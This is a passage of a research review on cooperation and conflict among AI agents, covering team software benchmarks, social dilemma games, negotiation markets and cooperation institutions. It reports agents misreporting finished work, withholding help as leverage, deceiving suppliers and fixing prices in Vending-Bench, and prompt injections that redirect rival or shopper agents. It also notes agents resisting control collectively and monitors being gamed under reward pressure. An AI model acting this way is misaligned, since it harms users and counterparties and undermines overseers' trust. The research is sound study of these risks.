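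Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied the software tasks more closely with five Claude models. Their sepsis test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to write a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The study compared how a team of one manager and eight programmers handled this conflict with how a single agent did.

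With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. But in the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A good result in one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do in another.

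Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, discover that it harmed patients, or try to fix the harm once they knew about it. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer significant. The adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and they were a weaker explanation for the gap in the news task.

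The tests of remedies are firmer evidence, because the researchers changed one feature of the team at a time. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became safety lead, with authority to change any file. This combination brought most teams back to about the level of a single agent, though Opus 4.6 stayed 8 points behind in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only in some cases.

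This supports both sides to some extent. As the doubters predicted, good behaviour in one agent did not carry over to a team of copies. But the agents seem to have had the necessary values and skills, and a clear assignment was often enough to get them to use them. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) goes further, arguing that a good structure can produce reliable group behaviour from unreliable agents, for example by giving the agents that check work different information.

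Teams outside these tests may have the same weakness. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a group of OpenAI agents that shared attack methods on a message board. The foundation knows of no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

### Crude instructions and absent users

One objection is that these agents had crude instructions and nobody to consult. It applies most strongly to the experiment with three languages. Three colleagues who discovered that they had ordered translations of one program into three different languages would probably sort it out in a short conversation, and many of the agents did eventually ask for a person. Anthropic reports that behaviour in real deployments inspired the test, but not how common that behaviour is. The experiment is evidence of what agents may do when people give them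 conflicting tasks and leave, but much weaker evidence about assistants that can contact their users.

It is weaker against the studies of teams. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the single agent the same impossible pair of goals, so the goals alone cannot explain why teams did worse. They also gave a single agent two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, to check that the successful teams were not simply responding to such a reminder.

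Consulting the users would remove misunderstandings but not conflicts of interest. If an assistant asks a selfish trader whether to cooperate, the trader will tell it to defect. Frequent questions also use up the time that people hoped to save by delegating. Sourbut and colleagues simplify in the opposite direction by assuming that users hand over every decision. Real arrangements will mostly fall somewhere in between.

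*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents which would individually accept human control can become unwilling to accept it when they act together.

It is easiest to give agents better instructions when they all have one owner. A company can write a safety document, appoint one agent as safety lead and give it access to every file. The assistants of 100 strangers have no common manager, and few of those strangers would let somebody else's agent overrule their own. They would first have to agree on who gets that authority, which is itself a cooperation problem.

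## Whether more capable agents cooperate better

The assistants of 100 strangers might solve some of their cooperation problems without a common manager if they were good enough at cooperating. If that ability grows with general capability, ordinary progress in AI will provide much of what the alignment-first view needs. More capable agents might cooperate better because they understand others better, notice deals that weaker agents would miss and reliably carry out their part. Or they might cooperate worse because they get better at working out their own advantage, which in a social dilemma means defecting.

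The first prediction fits agents that share a goal, and the second fits agents with mixed motives. This is consistent with Hammond and colleagues' view that miscoordination should shrink as agents improve but conflict may get worse. How well agents work together on a shared task is therefore weak evidence of whether they will cooperate in a social dilemma, and vice versa.

### Two agents working on one program

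*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation under something close to a pure common interest. In each of its 652 tasks, two AI agents get the same open-source program and each must add a different feature. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy, though they can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

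Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The gap was largest on tasks of medium technical difficulty. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

The same models did much better alone, and the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, so neither a lack of programming skill nor a lack of communication can explain the gap. The messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one failed task, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

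Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and sometimes claimed to have finished work that was missing from the merged program. In the remaining 26 per cent, communication failed, such as when a direct question got no answer.

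The researchers suspect that training contributes to this. Models learn to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But a colleague working on a separate copy makes many true claims that the model can't check. The study didn't test this hypothesis.

### Newer models and better organisation

Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, summed up the result in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*: "A single model is better than two agents sharing the work." That claim is too general, given results with later models. In May 2026 the benchmark's project, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5, including some for a team in which one agent led and both shared a task list and notepad. *Relic* (2026) compared a pair of agents organised by its own system against a single agent and an ordinary pair, all running on Claude Opus 4.6.

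| Source | Model | One agent | Two equal agents | Two agents with added organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | GPT-5 | about 50% | 25% | not tested |
| CooperBench | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| *Relic* (47 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% | 60% |

The single agents differ little, while the ordinary pairs range from 25 to 51 per cent. The improvement with GPT-5.5 may not be due to the model alone, because its pairs could also exchange code directly, which the pairs in the January study could not. Opus 4.6 is also newer than the models in that study, but its ordinary pairs did only half as well as one agent. So a more capable model alone doesn't reliably close the gap between pairs and single agents.

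Organising the pairs helped more, and both organised pairs slightly outperformed a single agent on the same model, though *Relic* reports on its authors' own system and found a difference of only two tasks. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5, removing the task list cut the organised team's successes from 31 of 50 to 20 of 48, and removing the notepad cut them to 15 of 46. Organisation also took time, as the lead agent typically worked for another two minutes after its partner had finished, mostly to combine the two features. Ordinary pairs had a new problem in 32 per cent of tasks, where they copied each other's changes until both had the same feature and the other feature was lost.

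Greater capability can't prevent failures that occur because an agent lacks a fact it needs, but it can help the agent use that fact once it has it. In one test from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a frontier model, a small model and a model from a second company all scored 0 when they had no information about a relevant change elsewhere. When given the same plan, the frontier models adapted every time and the small model adapted 60 per cent of the time.

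Among newer models, coordination doesn't consistently rise with capability either. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared place to store notes without telling them to coordinate. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials, but the company's much smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 45 of 49, and a model from Google's more expensive Pro range never did. Most of the variation came from whether agents wrote anything in the shared store, so a model that didn't coordinate may have been able to but never started.

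*CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams on simulated physical tasks, shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 did best in three of its four categories, but a small open model completed the most tasks in the fourth. The models' average success rate fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four.

A team may also become less useful as its agents improve, without becoming worse at cooperating. If one agent completes 50 per cent of tasks alone, a perfect team could add 50 percentage points, but if the agent completes 95 per cent, the team could add only 5. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect by varying the model and the team structure while keeping the tools and computing budget fixed.

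### Agents that withhold free help

Programming is hard, so a failed pair may simply have had too much to keep track of. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed nearly all of the difficulty. Ten copies of one model each hold some of 100 pieces of information. Each copy has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces. A public list shows who holds what. An agent can ask for a piece, and the holder can send it for free and keep a copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

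Across the eight models tested, general capability had almost no correlation with performance, though eight models are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship in either direction. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that and Claude Sonnet 4 65 per cent. High capability doesn't guarantee cooperation, since OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

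To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could ask for information and submit its tasks. When the system sent all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 per cent. In 39 per cent of the private notes it wrote before acting, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One of o3's notes called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

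The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share information is less convincing. It answered 95 per cent of requests in ordinary runs, yet reached only 17 per cent when the system made the requests. An unwilling agent should have withheld information in the ordinary runs too. The large number of automatic requests may instead have confused it.

Giving agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about 100 tasks. Spelling out the best procedure in three steps raised its output by 83 per cent. Such large effects from small changes are encouraging, but o3 still achieved only half of what the simple program did.

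Here o3 treated a shared task as a negotiation, against its instructions, and did badly as a result. This looks more like a habit from competitive situations than skilful pursuit of self-interest, so the second prediction doesn't explain this failure very well.

### Reasoning models in social dilemmas

Before language models became common, researchers often studied cooperation with sequential social dilemmas, in which an agent cooperates or defects through a long series of moves rather than a single choice. For example, it may harvest a shared crop slowly or quickly. Early results with language models favoured the first prediction. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that in GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents draw on a common resource, smaller models consistently used it up despite good intentions.

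The pattern is less simple for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a public goods game. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a project, which doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among the four. A player who contributes gets only 50 points back from their own contribution, so keeping the points is better whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends with 200 points, compared with 100 if they all keep their points.

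GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it had to work through 15 steps first. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same company, in this game and in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% |
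| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96% | 93% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without extra reasoning. The company that trained a model therefore seems to matter as much as whether the model reasons. Reasoning had a less consistent effect on how often models punished selfish players. o1 did so less often than GPT-4o, but the results for DeepSeek and Claude differed from game to game.

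The researchers also had groups of four agents play for ten rounds. Groups with only GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups with only o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of their contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. GPT-4o also contributed less as the rounds went on. Owners choosing between the two models would face the same problem as users choosing between selfish and considerate assistants.

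Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a larger game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so if all seven were in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Before contributing, agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not.

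| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning, one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |

Llama contributed roughly as many tokens as people had in an earlier experiment, where the average was 18.3. It relied mainly on rewards, while people had relied more on punishment.

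The reasoning models contributed less as a group, but o3-mini's contributions rose with reasoning effort across its three settings. The high-effort setting had only one run, which is little evidence, and its agents earned the least of any model. They earned 37 tokens per round, when each would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishing took one token from the punisher and three from the target, so punishment probably wasted much of what the agents gained from contributing.

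### When defection is the correct answer

As with the two traders' assistants, defecting is the correct answer to a game played once if the player's task is to earn as much as possible. These models' defection is therefore not necessarily a fault, though the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests one.

The models also had to decide what their goal was. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left it out of the instructions. In Li and Shirado's test of step-by-step reasoning, one set of steps that GPT-4o generated ended with ensuring its self-interest. A model that treats the game as an economics problem will look for the selfish equilibrium, and a better reasoner will find it more often. Selfish play here shows how the model interpreted an ambiguous request, and perhaps little about how it would act for a person who had said what she wanted.

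A high cooperation rate also doesn't show good character. GPT-4o may have contributed because generous answers are common in its training data, without working out what it would lose by contributing. That kind of cooperation could disappear once a model reasons for longer or someone takes advantage of it.

Two findings suggest that competence doesn't fully determine whether an agent defects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had time to find the selfish answer but still cooperated in more than 90 per cent of trials. o3 did poorly on the information-sharing task because it withheld help, even though the goal was explicit and helping had no downside. Training seems to influence what a capable agent aims for, and the agent then uses its reasoning to pursue that aim.

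Repeated games are a fairer test because even a selfish player can benefit from cooperating. Over ten rounds, the groups of o1 agents earned less than a fifth as much as the GPT-4o groups, a poor result even by selfish standards. However, Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain. The agents could see the history of earlier rounds, but they had little basis for planning ahead.

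These dilemma experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem persists with newer models. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, average performance without any mechanism to support cooperation was 0.072, close to what agents get when everyone defects.

### Cooperation in longer encounters

Real encounters rarely come with a payoff table. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia contest, in which 25 teams built agents for situations presented in ordinary language. In four of the settings, friends try to agree on a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, and two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, reality-show contestants play games such as the prisoner's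 dilemma and talk between rounds.

The final tests put each submitted agent in new situations with unfamiliar partners. In some tests, copies of the agent made up most of the group and had to keep cooperation going. In others, a single copy joined a group of other agents and had to pick up their habits. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a standard "rational" agent the organisers used for comparison.

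Agents scored lower when a situation called for persuasion, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the rational agent. An agent that calculates well but can't persuade others may recognise a joint gain and still fail to achieve it.

Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and could change only the code around it. This made the contest fair, but the results can't show whether more capable models cooperate better. Agents built on this one model still differed considerably in how well they cooperated. Several participants reported much higher scores in the practice situations, so some agents may have learned those situations instead of a general skill.

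### Whether games predict work

Games are cheap to run, so they would be very useful if they predicted how agents behave at work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested this in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, using 41 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models first played six games in two groups of five.

In one of these, the weakest-link game, the players' interests nearly align. Ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each receives twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. If all choose 10, each gets 10, and nobody gains by choosing less. Models came close to the best joint result in 64 per cent of cases. They did so in 2.4 per cent of cases in the public goods game, where players gain by holding back, and in 0.5 per cent in a game about sharing a common resource.

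Larger models cooperated more, but the effect was small. On a scale where 0 is the best joint result and 1 is the selfish equilibrium, a tenfold increase in size moved a model about 0.06 towards the best result. Reasoning versions were no less cooperative on average, which conflicts with the 2025 studies. This counts against a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish, but it doesn't refute the earlier results, because the models and games differ.

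Kumar and colleagues then had teams of the same models analyse data and write scientific reports. All the teams shared one budget. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows the predicted change in each score when a measure of a model's behaviour in a game is one standard deviation higher, adjusted for the model's size and its results on several ability tests.

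| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Taking more from a pool that other teams also need | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking more from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | unclear |
| Taking more when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Giving more to one's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

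The second row fits common sense and is the most consistent result. In that game, players use shared resources to improve their own work, but everyone fails if too little is left for the others. Models that took more of the shared resources wrote worse reports by all three measures.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Agents that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports, and more generous agents did worse on two of the three measures. The third and fourth rows describe nearly the same behaviour but show large effects in opposite directions, which can happen when two measures are too closely related for a statistical model to separate their effects. Although the study simulated 17,388 projects, each AI model has only one set of game results, so the comparison is based on 41 models.

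Kumar and colleagues describe the link between cooperative habits and better reports as predictive and don't claim that it is causal. Prompting agents to consider what others were thinking made them more cooperative in the games, but in the scientific work it improved only completeness.

The games may still be useful for screening, because one round of all six took about a minute and a half, compared with more than ten minutes for a single scientific project. But the projects gave every agent the same goal. A model that does well at them may work well with copies of itself, but bargaining for one user against another user's agent is a different task.

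## Whether stronger agents exploit people with weaker ones

Suppose a buyer values a used bicycle at 100 and the seller would accept as little as 60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to 40. If their agents bargain equally well and settle at 80, each user gains 20. If the seller's agent is stronger, it might get 92, which shifts 12 of the gains from the buyer to the seller, so the seller gains 32 and the buyer 8.

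If the agents had failed to agree, they would have wasted the whole 40, and both users would have known they had no deal. Exploitation is harder to notice. The buyer paid less than the bicycle is worth to her, and she may never learn that a better agent would have got it for 80.

Both agents served their users faithfully and both users gained, so better alignment wouldn't get the buyer her 12 back. The transfer can also lead to waste. Suppose a stronger agent costs 5. If only the seller buys one, he ends with 27 instead of 20, and the buyer has 8. If she then buys one as well, the price returns to 80 and each has 15. Each does better by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and end up 5 worse off than when they started.

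### Unequal models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate the prices of real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both agents saw the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. Nine models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, negotiated with one another as both buyer and seller over 50 products, with five budgets for each.

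The researchers estimated how much a user loses by having a weak agent. Their baseline was two copies of DeepSeek-R1, and they replaced one copy with a weaker model. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from list price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (standard) |
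| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The last column shows the effect on payments, and the percentage effect on profit can be much larger. If a dealer paid 80 for something that would normally sell for 100, a price 14 per cent lower cuts his profit from 20 to 6. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and expensive properties dominate the average payment, which was about $1.4 million.

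Sellers had more to lose from a weak agent than buyers did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. One likely reason is that a buyer's agent would usually pay no more than the list price, even if it bargained badly. If so, a weak agent is riskier for someone selling her car or her own work than for a shopper who can see a price tag.

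The protection sometimes failed. Some weaker agents told the seller how much they could spend, the seller asked for that amount, and the agents paid more than the list price. Qwen2.5-7B, an even smaller model, went over its user's budget in 11.8 per cent of cases, while most of the stronger models did so in less than 3 per cent. Agents also won smaller discounts when their budgets were generous. Part of this difference is probably automatic, because an agent with a budget below the list price can only accept a discounted offer.

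o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed relatively few deals as a seller, and GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit.

### A market among colleagues

A trial with people's own belongings is more informative than a simulation, because simulated buyers don't care what they end up with. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) had Claude agents trade for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

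Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. The researchers also ran three simulated markets with the same people and goods, and didn't tell anyone how the markets differed. One used only Opus. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

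Random assignment makes this good evidence that the model caused the difference. The exact price effects are less certain, because agents chose which deals to make, and part of Opus's advantage may have come from spotting better opportunities. Buyers with weaker agents lost about as much as sellers with weaker agents, unlike in the study by Zhu and colleagues. This fits the idea that list prices protect buyers, since second-hand goods don't have them.

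Anthropic also reports that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.06 with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus. But an average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. In a more direct test, participants ranked the four markets by what their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Random rankings would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

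The test suggests that the difference was hard to see, even for people who could compare the results side by side. A person who uses one agent in an ordinary market can't make that comparison, because they see only one result. The test included too few people to show that nobody noticed the difference.

### Instructions, attacks and fast replies

Giving everyone the same model would not make bargaining equal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any differences between them came from the instructions. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer.

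Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached agreement more often but got a smaller share of the gain when they did. Agents instructed to be dominant got more from the deals they made but created less total value for the two sides. A friendly style therefore seems to reduce waste but leave the user more open to exploitation.

The entry that took the most for itself did so partly through prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in ordinary text so that a model obeys them. It used this to make the other agent reveal its position, then resisted any terms worse for itself than that position. The agents it dealt with rated the experience among the worst 4 per cent in the contest, which kept the entry from winning overall.

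The best all-round entry told its agent to prepare thoroughly and to hide its plans from the other side. That agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, and it did better than 93 per cent of entries at claiming value and better than 97 per cent at leaving the other side satisfied. An agent can therefore negotiate strongly without treating the other side badly, at least when the parties have several issues to trade against each other.

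In Anthropic's office market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once the researchers allowed for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction. The two results are compatible, because the employees made a few remarks about tone in a short interview, while the contestants tested and revised their instructions over several days, and at least one looked for technical weaknesses. The skill this takes may be as unequally distributed as access to good models. The person who wrote the injection attack worked for a company that provides AI negotiation to large corporations.

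Dishonest businesses can also target shoppers' agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated markets in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others tried prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and injected commands often made them send all their payments to the dishonest business.

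Using a stronger model did not prevent another weakness, a bias towards the first offer. The agents accepted the first offer in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and hardly ever chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the false claims well, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

Accepting the first offer does no harm when the offers are equally good. But suppose a meal is worth 20 to a customer, the first restaurant to reply charges 12 and the third charges 8. If her agent accepts the first offer, she pays 4 more than she would have paid the third restaurant. If the first restaurant also lacks the outdoor seating she asked for, the study counts the meal as worth nothing to her, so she loses 12. Bansal and colleagues warn that if agents choose this way, businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell.

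### Who gets a good agent

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) defines its title term as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in their quality and number. Access depends on price, language, skill and whether anyone offers the service. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability, temperament and the tools and data an agent can use. Number matters because someone with many agents can try several approaches at once, although the benefit is smaller when the agents are alike.

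Sharp and colleagues argue that this differs from earlier technological divides because agents act on people's behalf, can be used in large numbers, and compete directly with one another. In the bicycle example, the stronger agent got its extra 12 from the buyer, whereas a neighbour's faster laptop doesn't slow yours down. They also suggest that a basic tier of agents may be good enough for most uses. That seems more likely for filling in a form than for bargaining, where "good enough" depends on the other side's agent.

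The opposing case is that cheap agents could most help the people who are worst at bargaining today, even if richer people have better agents. Many people dislike haggling, don't know what things should cost and lack the time to compare shops, while companies employ professionals for all of this. An agent could compare prices, spot misleading offers and negotiate for them. Sharp and colleagues add that public agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who can't manage the paperwork now. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could do much to reduce the great power that online platforms already have over their users.

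Some experimental results support this. Even GPT-3.5 got 3 per cent off the list price from a much stronger seller. On a $30,000 car, a person who never haggles would save about $900 with the weak agent and about $1,800 with the strong one. With the weak agent, she would be worse off than a neighbour with the strong one but better off than with no agent, unless sellers respond by raising their list prices.

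In the Microsoft simulation, an open model with only 20 billion parameters got better results for restaurant customers than GPT-4o did. But it was also one of the models misled by false claims, so a cheap agent may serve people well only when businesses are honest.

The evidence that AI narrows gaps between people comes mostly from workplaces, where several studies found that AI tools helped less experienced staff most. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this will carry over to agents that do the whole job themselves. It is even less certain for bargaining, because bargaining agents compete with each other, unlike writing tools. None of the four negotiation and marketplace experiments compared people with weak agents to people who bargained for themselves, so none directly tests whether agents narrow gaps in bargaining.

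People who expect agents to do much of our trading have suggested a basic service that gives everyone a competent agent, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would protect the bicycle buyer from a much stronger agent, but they could also shut her out of shops that use one.

### Making an agent wary without making it dishonest

Developers can try to train weak agents to be harder to exploit, but the training may also teach them to deceive. Suppose a seller claims that someone else has offered 95 for the bicycle. A trusting agent offers 96, while a wary one asks for proof or prepares to walk away. An agent can learn to be wary by practising against dishonest opponents. But if the training rewards only the money it ends up with, the agent may also learn to invent rival offers itself.

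Something like this seems to have happened with Claude in a test run by the company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test as one in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a simulated year and deals with suppliers, some of them hostile. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. Each agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

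Claude Opus 4.6 followed that instruction literally. According to the website Claude World, it told a supplier that it bought only from him, although it had also ordered from his competitors, and got a 40 per cent price cut. It also organised its three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. It avoided paying refunds and listed this among its successes at the end of the year.

Anthropic attributed such behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. The Cooperative AI Foundation slightly overstates the change when it reports that the behaviour then disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception but still some price cartels, though fewer than with earlier models. Opus 4.8 also did worse at running a business. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model had got somewhat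 worse at handling adversarial situations and resisting prompt injection, probably because Anthropic had removed the training.

One would expect this difficulty, but the two models may differ in other ways, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive bargaining returned with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That model lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. Unless Anthropic had brought back the old training, something else can also produce this behaviour.

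Later results suggest the problem isn't limited to one company. In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record balance of $11,182 in the solo test while inventing supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In an Arena round that month, it came second with about $7,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

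All of this happened in a simulation with no real customers, under an instruction that invites ruthlessness. An agent may treat such a test as a game in which bluffing is allowed. The results show what capable agents can do when profit is the only goal, but they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in real businesses.

An agent can be wary without being dishonest. The best all-round agent in the negotiation contest guarded its plans and still left the other side satisfied. Developers could therefore try to reward agents for resisting lies and penalise them for lying. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that adding another model to watch for bad behaviour will not be enough. As long as cheating earns a high reward, training pushes agents to cheat in ways that the watching model misses. Reducing the reward for cheating would help. For example, if a supplier could check a rival's quote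 before cutting his price, buyers would have no reason to invent one.

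## Whether contracts, mediators and reputation can sustain cooperation

Letting a supplier check a rival's quote changes the rules of a negotiation without changing either agent's goals. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that well-functioning markets always depend on rules. Even a simple sale relies on property law to settle who owns the goods, contract law to hold people to their promises, and agency law to settle when one person can bind another. Traders have also made private arrangements, such as keeping records of past conduct or forming clubs that exclude cheats.

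On this view, a buyer can deal with a stranger without knowing much about his character, because he would lose by cheating. But people built these institutions for other people, and Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to need digital versions.

A cooperation mechanism changes the rules of an interaction so that cooperation is stable, without changing what the agents want. If such mechanisms work and someone supplies them, agents that each serve only their own user could still reach good joint results. In theory, repetition, reputation, contracts and mediators can each solve the prisoner's dilemma.

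### Four ways out of the prisoner's dilemma

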